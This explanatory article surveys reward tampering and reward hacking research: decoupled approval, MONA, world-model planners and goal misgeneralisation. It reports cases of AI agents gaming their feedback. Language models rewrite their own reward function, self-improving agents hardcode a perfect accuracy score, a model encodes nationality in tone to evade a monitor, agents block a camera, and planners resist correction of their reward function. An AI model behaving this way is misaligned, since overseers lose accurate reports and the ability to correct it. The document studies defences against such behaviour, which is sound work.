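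*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A robot might rewrite the program that calculates its score, or it might cover the camera that the program relies on. Tampering is harder to distinguish from exploiting a poor reward when an agent legitimately produces part of its own evaluation, such as the tests that its code must pass.

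How much an agent can tamper with its feedback depends partly on the learning algorithm. In offline DPO, nothing the model writes during training can change a label. PPO and GRPO score fresh outputs, so an output that interferes with the scoring affects the next update. In Q-learning with a replay buffer, one corrupted reward can be reused in many updates. Agents that plan with a learned world model can use their current reward function to evaluate future states, which gives them no reason to replace that function.

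With DPO, a model has more opportunity to corrupt its feedback if developers collect the next round of preference pairs from its own answers. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a related problem in training on human preferences. If a model's better answers also tend to promote a certain brand, training on people's preference for those answers reinforces the promotion too. This can happen even if the model does not detect that it is in training.

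### Tampering by language models

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, although no task had trained them to do so. They did this in fewer than 1% of held-out tests, but further training against cheating did not eliminate the behavior. According to the review, such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally.

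Self-improving agents have more opportunities to corrupt their feedback. In these systems, a language model repeatedly edits its own harness, the program that runs the model, gives it tools and records its results. After each round of edits, the system tests the new version and decides whether to keep it. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) illustrates the danger with a long, mostly harmless edit in which two lines save a fixed accuracy of 1.0 in place of the measured value.

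Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to audit published runs of five self-improving systems. The auditor reported tampering in 18% of rounds for the system with the lowest rate and 85% for the one with the highest. These rates are rough, because when the researchers planted tampering in recorded edits, the auditor located about 75% of it and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless edits. Their definition of tampering is also broad enough to include errors such as attributing a result to the wrong version, whether or not the error raised a score.

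### Acting on one action and learning from another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for an algorithm that would not learn to tamper even if nobody noticed the tampering. Their agents learn from approval scores instead of rewards. A supervisor scores each action, taking its long-term consequences into account. In the corridor, for example, a supervisor would approve of stepping down from S1, although the immediate reward is 0. Because the scores already account for the future, the agent can learn from each score separately, with the discount factor set to 0. Training each action only on its immediate score is called myopic optimisation.

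Approval alone does not prevent tampering. If an action corrupts the feedback and the agent then receives a score for that action, the score is already corrupt. One solution would be to have a supervisor score every action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would constantly have to wait. Decoupled approval avoids the wait. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor to score the other, k. The update uses only the action in the query:

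θ ← θ + α × score of k × ∇ log π(k | s)

Suppose an agent can work or tamper, and its policy chooses each with equal probability. The supervisor's approval score is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor gives. Under ordinary approval learning, the agent receives 1 when it works and 0 + 10 = 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper.

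Decoupled approval gives four equally likely combinations. As in the corridor example, the policy has one adjustable number for each action, and the step size is 1. The last column shows the change in the number for the "working" action.

| Carried out | Queried | Recorded score | Change for working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | +5.5 |
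| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | −5 |

Queries about working receive an average score of (1 + 11) / 2 = 6, and queries about tampering receive (0 + 10) / 2 = 5. Both averages are 5 points too high, but working still scores 1 point higher than tampering, as it should. The average change for working is +0.25, the same as if tampering had no effect on the scores. Ordinary approval learning would give an average change of −2.25.

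The proof for policy gradients generalises this calculation. The recorded score is the true approval plus the corruption, so the average update has two parts. The first is the average update that the agent would make with honest feedback. The second is the average corruption multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s), because the algorithm samples the two actions independently. This last average is always zero because the probabilities must add up to 1. The corruption therefore acts like a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. Unlike a good baseline, it makes single updates much noisier, with changes of +5.5 and −5 around an average of +0.25.

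### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also applied decoupling to Q-learning, and found that independently sampling the action the agent takes and the action it asks about was not enough. When tampering has the highest estimated value, a Q-learning agent both tampers and asks about tampering on most steps.

Suppose the agent chooses its favoured action 90% of the time, both when it acts and when it queries. While it favours tampering, the average corruption is 9, so queries about working return 10 on average and queries about tampering return 9. The estimate for working slowly climbs towards 10 and overtakes the estimate for tampering. The agent then favours working, and the average corruption drops to 1. Queries about working now return only 2 on average, and because the agent makes them on most steps, the estimate for working falls quickly. The estimate for tampering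 stays near 9 because the agent rarely updates it, so within a few steps the agent favours tampering again.

An importance-sampling correction fixes this by dividing the step size by the probability of the query. A query that the agent makes 10% of the time then moves its estimate nine times as far as one that it makes 90% of the time. Both estimates therefore move at the same average speed, and Uesato and colleagues proved that the gap between them converges to the true difference in approval. Policy gradients don't need the correction because their update already contains the division: ∇ log π(k | s) = ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s).

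The researchers tested this on a two-action problem with the same scores of 1, 0 and +10, running each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, decoupled Q-learning favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. Without the correction, it did so in only 15, and ordinary approval Q-learning never did. The policy-gradient version succeeded in 95 runs. In the other five, the starting policy favoured tampering so strongly that the agent rarely tried anything else.

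### The door task in REALab

The main experiments took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. The agent receives feedback as a score, represented by the distance between two blocks in the room, which it can push, carry or throw. Moving one block corrupts only the next score, while moving the other corrupts every later score too. The researchers evaluate the agent on its true reward, which doesn't pass through the blocks.

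In the door task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and can stand on a sensor to unlock a room with a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded and true feedback ever differed by more than 10. They trained the standard reinforcement learning agent three times and each of the others twice, and averaged the results over 5,000 episodes.

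| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards received its score directly and had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from knocking into them by accident. Decoupled policy gradient matched this rate, but decoupled Q-learning did not. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well when a neural network stores the estimates. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between training runs, except under standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20.

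The largest drop, from 78% to 26% or 18%, came before any decoupling. Myopic optimisation explains part of it. The approval agents tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but they did not go looking for one. They also had better feedback than the standard agent, because their approval scores came from the network of the agent with secure rewards, which had already learned the task. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from myopia and how much from the better feedback. The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate, since the approval agents in each pair differed only in whether their feedback was decoupled.

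Penalising tampering with a learned detector failed, because the agent found ways to tamper undetected, a danger that detectors in language-model training share.

### When tampering does not shift all scores equally

The proofs assume that tampering adds the same amount to every score, whichever action the agent has asked about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. The example with 1, 0 and 10, again with an evenly split policy, shows which violations matter.

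| Effect of carrying out the tampering | Average score for working | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every score | 6 | 5 |
| Replaces every score with 10 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Adds 10 only to queries about tampering | 1 | 5 |

Replacing every score shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.5, so the agent learns more slowly but still in the right direction. If the agent tampered on every step, the gap would be zero and it would learn nothing.

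Decoupling fails when an action raises the scores of queries about that same action, such as by persuading the supervisor that tampering is a good idea. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising, and suspect that decoupling can still work if the agent rarely takes them. In the example, if the agent tampers with probability p, queries about tampering get an average score of 10p. This is lower than the score of 1 for working when p is below 10%. An agent that starts out tampering less than 10% of the time would therefore learn to tamper less, while one that starts out tampering half the time would learn to tamper more.

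The problem is harder for language models because when a person rates a model's answer, the answer is the query. A misleading answer corrupts its own score as soon as the rater reads it, even if no user ever sees it. Sampling a second answer gives no protection, because the corruption depends on the query and not on the action carried out.

### The demands on the approver

Decoupled approval also requires a supervisor who can foresee the consequences of actions. In the door task, a trained network acted as the supervisor for about 100 million steps, far more than people could score. People would also have to judge actions without seeing their results, because the agent never carries some of them out. Uesato and colleagues suggest letting supervisors approve larger actions, such as going to a location, instead of single movements. They also point to earlier approval-based agents that learned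 simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. But larger actions give the agent more opportunity to tamper while carrying them out, which makes decoupling more important.

The method has not become standard for language models. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of how language models learn from rewards, listed decoupled feedback as a direction worth exploring. Myopic optimisation, the other half of the proposal, has received more attention.

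### MONA

An agent can prepare over several steps to exploit its feedback. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. The term covers both tampering and exploiting a badly written reward, and it requires at least two steps that are each necessary for the high score but not sufficient alone. A single bad action that scores well, such as a flattering answer, is single-step reward hacking.

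MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it changes what the agent maximises when it chooses an action:

ordinary: immediate reward + discounted later rewards
MONA: immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens. If the agent covers a camera now to collect more reward ten steps later, ordinary training credits that action with the later reward. MONA does not, so covering the camera scores well only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

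Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward beyond the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. In their causal analysis, an ordinary agent's action influences later states, which influence later rewards, which count towards its objective. MONA's objective leaves out later rewards but includes the current approval, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the person who gives that approval.

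MONA works with both policy-gradient and value-based methods. With policy gradients, developers cut each recorded episode into single steps and run the usual update on each. With value-based methods, they set the discount factor to 0 and add the approval to the reward. GRPO would need more adjustment, because developers would have to score each step separately and compare it with alternatives for the same step.

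### Tests on code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both training methods used the same score for each step and differed only in whether the last step's score also affected the update to the first step.

In the coding test, the model first wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct test cases, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. It scored highly on its own tests but badly on a hidden set of better ones. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones. The researchers trained each agent ten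 times. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so its starting behaviour was somewhat artificial.

In the loan test, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to this limit. The ordinary agent exceeded it by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more critically for some applicants than for others. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The results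 were similar across five training runs of each agent.

A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but this penalty may not be why the ordinary agent hid the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded such mentions, and the agent still used tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

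The third test involved tampering with a sensor. On a small grid, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can push in both boxes if it first blocks the camera with one of them. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final figures extracted from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Ordinary PPO exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

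MONA might have succeeded only because the agent never discovered the trick. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent unlearned the behaviour in about the time it needed to learn the task from scratch. Another experiment, with two agents bidding against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents tried it and then stopped, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

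### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer who can't predict an action's consequences might try to observe them before approving it. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. Although the agent had no future self to coordinate with, it again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the tone influenced the frozen copy's decision.

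Farquhar and colleagues rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on what the agent achieves. In the safest kind, the overseer considers whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. Less safe kinds use a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, or a simulation of what the agent would do next. In the least safe kind, the overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real world and approves of whatever scored well, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

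Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera test with two small classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. The best agent never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original agents trained for about a million, and most of Heath's results come from a single run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether learned approval would remain safe if the agent trained long enough to become competent.

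### Hacks within a single step

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding test, for example, the model could still write a program that recognised its own test inputs and returned the expected answers. Standard training of chatbots on human preferences is already myopic in this sense because it scores one answer at a time, yet the chatbots still learn to exploit their reward models.

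*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations. When a policy trained on single replies, its reward-model score kept rising while its performance on a separate benchmark first improved and then declined. Training on whole conversations produced similar curves. The two kinds of training also led to some of the same exploits, such as asking several questions at once.

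Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect if each step is small enough for an overseer to evaluate. A step might be one turn of dialogue or one request to a website. Developers can also let the agent optimise over a few steps. In the camera test, longer horizons helped the agent complete the task when the approval was unreliable, but they also made it more likely to block the camera. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera required more boxes. Developers rarely know how many steps a hack would take, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

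### What myopia costs

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is perfect. They also prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent performs at least as well as the expert, so MONA could do better than imitation. But an overseer can't approve of a strategy whose value they don't see. For example, MONA would probably not have learned the move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant.

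*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) measured the effect of short-sighted rewards without any such approval. It trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to gather information over several steps. Agents rewarded for the final outcome planned nearly optimally, while agents rewarded for immediate progress chose whatever looked most informative for the next step alone. A third reward gave feedback at every step but left the best overall strategy unchanged, and planning stayed close to optimal. That design would not replace MONA, because if the best-scoring strategy is a hack, the reward preserves it.

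In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, describes a similar trade-off. It argues that myopic training should leave much less room for reward hacking, although it reduces performance and a very capable agent could still exploit the approval.

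The self-improving agents that Wang and colleagues audited would need a different remedy. Those systems keep or discard a whole version of the harness based on its measured results, much as evolution strategies select policies by total reward. Developers can't make per-step updates myopic because these systems don't have any. The closest equivalent would be for an overseer to read and approve each edit before the new version runs.

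## Agents that plan with a learned model of the world

An agent that plans with a model of the world predicts the results of its options and scores them before it acts. Developers can choose the reward function that scores these predictions, and people can check the predictions. Neither is possible with a model-free learner, because it doesn't predict future states and it learns from rewards that its own actions may already have corrupted.

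### The rocks-and-diamonds example

To show why the choice of reward function matters, Everitt and colleagues use a small grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The grid holds one diamond and two rocks, and the reward at each step is

diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area + rock setting × rocks in the goal area

Each setting is either 1 or −1. The designers want 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with the settings reversed. A user corrects both settings if the agent walks past the user. Each setting also has its own grid cell, and stepping on that cell flips the setting.

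Suppose the agent has only three routes to the objects. The shortest goes past the user and leaves 10 steps to collect reward for whatever the agent has put in the goal area. Walking around the user leaves 9 steps. Walking around the user and flipping the diamond setting on the way leaves 7, with both settings at 1. The table shows how three kinds of planner score these routes.

| Route | Standard planner | Current reward, considers changes | Current reward, ignores changes |
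|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| Around the user | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Around the user, flipping the diamond setting | 21 | 7 | 14 |

A standard planner predicts the rewards it will receive on each route, adds them up and takes the route with the highest total. If it passes the user, it earns reward only for the diamond, for a total of 10. If it walks around the user, it earns 2 per step for the two rocks, for a total of 18. If it also flips the diamond setting, it earns reward for all three objects, for a total of 21, so it chooses to tamper with the setting.

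Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed current-reward planning in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. The planner predicts states instead of rewards and scores each predicted state with its current reward function, so it gains nothing just by rewriting that function. But it must also predict its own later actions, which depend on the reward function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle this, which they call TI-considering and TI-ignoring. TI stands for time inconsistency, the problem that an agent with a changing reward function may later undo its own work.

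A TI-considering planner works backwards from the last step. For every state and every pair of settings the agent might have by then, it works out which action the agent would choose, then uses those answers to work out the step before, and so on back to the present. In the example, the agent predicts that after meeting the user it will push in the diamond, which counts as −1 per step under the present settings. That route scores −10, so the agent walks around the user and collects rocks. It doesn't flip the diamond setting either, because it would then push in the diamond along with the rocks.

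A TI-ignoring planner assumes that it will pursue its current settings to the end, even if they are changed. It therefore expects to collect two rocks on any route, so it takes the shortest, which scores 20. The user then corrects the settings, and at the next step the agent replans with the new ones and pushes in the diamond.

By the designers' standard, the TI-ignoring planner scores 10, the standard planner −7 and the TI-considering planner −18. The TI-considering planner does worst because it protects a faulty reward function. It would also protect a correct one from accidental damage, so the better choice depends on whether developers worry more about such damage or about being unable to correct the reward function.

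The TI-ignoring planner doesn't seek correction, however, so people have to bring the correction to it. If the user stood one step off the shortest path, a visit would add two steps, out and back, and the agent would score 16. Walking straight on would score 20, so the agent would carry on with the wrong settings.

### Tracing the incentive to tamper

Everitt and colleagues derive these results from causal influence diagrams. The nodes in a diagram represent the agent's decisions, facts about the world and rewards, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise.

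For a standard planner, such a chain runs from an action to the next reward function and on to the next reward. Current-reward planning removes the arrow from the next reward function to the next reward. The TI-considering planner still has a longer chain, which runs from its action to the next reward function, its next action, the resulting state, and finally the reward that the present function assigns to that state. The TI-ignoring planner breaks this chain too, because it imagines next actions that don't depend on the next reward function. Diagrams can only rule incentives out, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

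The result also assumes that the causal effects omitted from the diagram are absent in reality. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, the agent may have an incentive to rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on later versions of the reward function. For the TI-considering planner, Everitt and colleagues add a third condition, that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with the reward function to learn something from the user's reaction.

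The idea of ignoring future changes comes from Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave like a TI-ignoring planner, and some forms of Sarsa like a TI-considering one. Their results describe the incentives of ideal planners, and they did not test any of these designs on trained agents.

### Influence over data and observations

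In another design, the agent treats the right reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Suppose the agent considers the two opposite pairs of settings equally likely. If it meets the user, it will learn which pair is right and earn either 20 or 10, an average of 15. If it avoids the user, anything it pushes into the goal area is as likely to lose reward as to earn it, so it expects 0. Unlike the TI-ignoring planner, this agent would therefore seek out the user's corrections.

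Such an agent can still influence the data it learns from. It has an incentive to make the data more informative, though not to falsify them, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. It may also ignore a correction that it judges uninformative. It makes that judgement using the designers' assumptions about how corrections relate to the right reward function, which it can't check against experience because it never observes the right reward.

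Current-reward planning also does not stop an agent from feeding false observations to an intact reward function. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four cells at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. If the planner scores predicted camera images, four fake diamonds score higher than one real one, whichever version of the reward function the planner uses.

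Bill Hibbard proposed scoring the world model's estimate of the state instead of the image. An accurate estimate would still put the real diamond where the agent left it. This works only if the reward function reads the estimate correctly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a model represents 90% confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The old reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering planner could therefore have a reason to resist updates to its world model as well as to its reward function.

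### Human feedback on imagined behaviour

A world model also lets people teach an agent about dangers it has never met. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST for this purpose. It has three steps:

1. Train a world model on recorded behaviour, which needs no rewards.
2. Use the model to generate imagined behaviour, ask a person to label each move as good, neutral or unsafe, and train a reward model on the labels. Repeat until the person is satisfied.
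3. Let the agent plan in the real environment with both models.

ReQueST searches for four kinds of imagined behaviour: runs that the reward model is unsure about, runs unlike any so far, and runs with very low or very high predicted reward. The high-reward runs test for reward hacking. The search may find a flaw in the reward model that a planner could exploit, and a person can then label the behaviour as bad before the agent acts on it.

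Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a task in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. The agent trained in the corner near the goal and then had to start from the corner near the trap. They designed the task so that ordinary exploration would rarely reach the trap, and a program simulated the human user. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods queried the user only about states that an agent had visited during training, so they learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

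*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena with three apples, one of them behind a gate. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching clips generated by the learned model and drawing a curve for each showing how good the situation was at every moment. The agent repeatedly used the model to predict the outcomes of 128 random action sequences, each 100 steps long, and carried out the first 50 steps of the best one.

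When the arena had open edges, the agent ate two apples on average and caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard model-free agent. All the falls during its training were mistakes by the contractors. The model-free agent ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to.

A second arena tested tampering. As in REALab, the distance between two blocks set the recorded reward. The model-free agent barely did the task. It pushed the blocks apart instead, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode. Only ReQueST's agents collected apples. They scored imagined images with a learned reward model, so moving the blocks could not raise their scores. The contractors had also marked any approach to the blocks as bad, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that feedback from the effect of scoring imagined images. Rahtz and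 colleagues note that such feedback protects only against tampering that people can recognise.

### Preferences with reasons

ReQueST takes a lot of computer time to generate its questions. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) let a person produce the imagined behaviour instead. They trained a world model on 600 recorded drives in a car-racing game. A user then drove inside the model for about five minutes, sometimes driving properly and sometimes making deliberate mistakes. Their method, DROPJ, cuts these drives into short clips and shows them to the user in pairs.

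The user first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is, it wins automatically, and the reward model is trained to predict that choice with probability 1. If both are safe, the user picks the better one, but the target probability is only 0.75. Under the standard preference formula, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, and training doesn't widen the gap beyond that. With a target of 1, training keeps widening the gap, so a breach of safety lowers the score more than slow driving does.

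DROPJ needed about 66 minutes of feedback, while ReQueST needed about 102 minutes, plus four hours of waiting for the computer to generate clips. DROPJ's car spent significantly less time on the grass than versions of the same method without safety questions, though it covered less track than the best of those versions. With answers from a second user, the car stayed off the grass in all ten test drives and scored 2,086 on average. A model-free agent trained on the game's true reward scored about 2,800, but drove on grass for roughly 50,000 steps while learning. DROPJ's car had no unsafe steps during training because it trained entirely in the world model, although the recorded drives included some deliberate mistakes.

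The method depends on accurate answers to the safety questions. When the researchers corrupted more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the car became much less safe. The two users rarely disagreed about such pairs. However, both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, some because they were ambiguous and others because the world model had produced impossible images.

### Exploiting errors in the model

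A planner may select the same impossible images that are a nuisance to a person labelling clips. It searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and an error in the model can make a bad plan look excellent. Researchers call this model exploitation. A correct reward function doesn't prevent it, because the function scores predicted states that will never occur.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze where the agent's learned model wrongly lets it pass through a wall. The imagined shortcut reaches the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. A person asked which run does the task better may choose the shortcut, and the reward model then learns to favour the error. Feedback on imagined behaviour can therefore make the agent exploit the model's errors more.

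Their remedy is to ask which run is more realistic and to correct the world model with the answers. It uses the same formula as a reward model, but replaces each run's score with the log-probability that the world model gives it. Most of the questions are about situations where several copies of the model make different predictions. In 10×10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions came from random situations.

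A program that knew the true maze gave all the answers, so the method has not been tested with human error. The experiment measured the model's accuracy but not whether a planner exploited the model less. Building a world model from such answers alone needs far more data. It took around a million answers to match a model learned from a thousand recorded moves.

Some older remedies subtract a penalty from the predicted reward where copies of the model make different predictions, and others end a simulated run early when the predictions differ too much. Both make the planner cautious by keeping the agent close to situations that its training data cover, so the agent loses some of the benefit of having a model.

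Only a near-perfect model removes the problem entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real world. The paper proves that, when the planner can choose among all policies, every learned model is exploitable unless it ranks policies in exactly their real-world order or rates them all equal. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

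Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without a large one. For rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

Here δ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any action, and ε is the size of reversal the designers will tolerate. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that count. If ε is 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ is 0.01 and 101 steps when δ is 0.0001. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times more accurate. The formula describes the worst case, and a typical model may allow longer plans.

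An attacker who corrupts the recorded experience can also distort the learned model and bias the agent's plans. According to *TRAP* (2026), researchers have studied this danger less than attacks on model-free agents.

### Reading and vetoing plans

People can't veto a plan unless they can read it. Modern world models usually predict in a latent space, a compressed set of numbers whose meaning the network develops during training. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' basic racing game, the model compresses each image from 21,168 numbers to 32. It predicts the next 32 partly from a memory of 256 more numbers. A decoder converts the 32 numbers back into an image for the user. But the reward model also takes the memory as input, so it can respond to information that the image doesn't show. Rahtz and colleagues avoided this mismatch by giving their reward model the same decoded images that people saw.

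Some newer world models, such as V-JEPA 2, predict only in latent space, without needing to produce images. To inspect their plans, people would have to train a separate decoder and trust that it leaves out nothing important. Even a perfect decoder would show only what the model predicts, so a plan to cross a bridge would look safe if the model wrongly predicted that the bridge would hold.

The slowness of human review is another obstacle. In Rahtz and colleagues' arena, the agent carried out 50 steps between plans in less than a second, while a contractor took about 90 seconds to draw a curve for a clip of that length. A simple veto would be quicker, but Kazantzidis and colleagues' user still needed about 8 seconds to judge a pair of clips that each lasted under a second. So people could realistically review a robot's route across a building but not each movement along it.

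An automatic check could keep up, but a planner can propose many alternatives. Suppose a check wrongly approves 1% of dangerous plans, and its errors are independent. If the planner submits 128 dangerous plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 72%. A planner that has learned to predict the check's decisions could test plans inside its own model and submit only one it predicts will pass. To prevent this, designers would have to leave the check out of the planner's model, just as the TI-ignoring planner leaves out future corrections.

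As of 2026, people in these experiments inspect imagined behaviour while the reward model is learning, not while the agent is acting. For example, once Kazantzidis and colleagues' car is on the track, it carries out its plans without human review. The evidence that inspection improves safety comes from racing games and small simulated arenas, and none of these studies measured how often a person able to veto plans would catch a dangerous one.

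## Reading an agent's value estimates to find out what it pursues

A value estimate is quicker to read than a plan because it is a single number. If an agent estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, an auditor can present it with many situations, see which ones raise the estimate, and infer what the agent is trying to reach.

An audit of this kind has to test three separate properties of the value estimate. The estimate is accurate if it matches the reward the agent goes on to earn. It has influence if changing it would change the agent's action. It is faithful if it follows the designers' goal rather than something that merely accompanied that goal during training.

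In the corridor, suppose the designers want the agent to fetch a parcel that has always been in the goal cell. A PPO agent's critic gives S3 a value of 1. This estimate is accurate if the agent earns 1 from there. It has no influence once training ends, because the policy runs without the critic. If the value stays at 1 after someone removes the parcel, the estimate isn't faithful.

### An agent that ran past the coin

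CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a PPO agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach.

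The agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was what the designers intended, but reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always happened together in training, so the agent got the same reward whichever goal it pursued.

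The agent's success rate can hide this problem. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a simple program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind the agent.

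### What the critic rated highly

Langosco and colleagues then compared the average ratings that the agent's critic gave to 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The ratings were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. An auditor who knew that the designers cared about the coin could have found the fault from these ratings alone.

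The researchers also made attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the critic's output. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. This is weaker evidence, because it is hard to tell from such maps whether a feature raises or lowers the output (dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise it). Comparing images with and without a coin tests the question more directly.

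In a further experiment, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest ratings when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached one. If the policy had pursued what the critic rated highly, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The researchers conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to move right.

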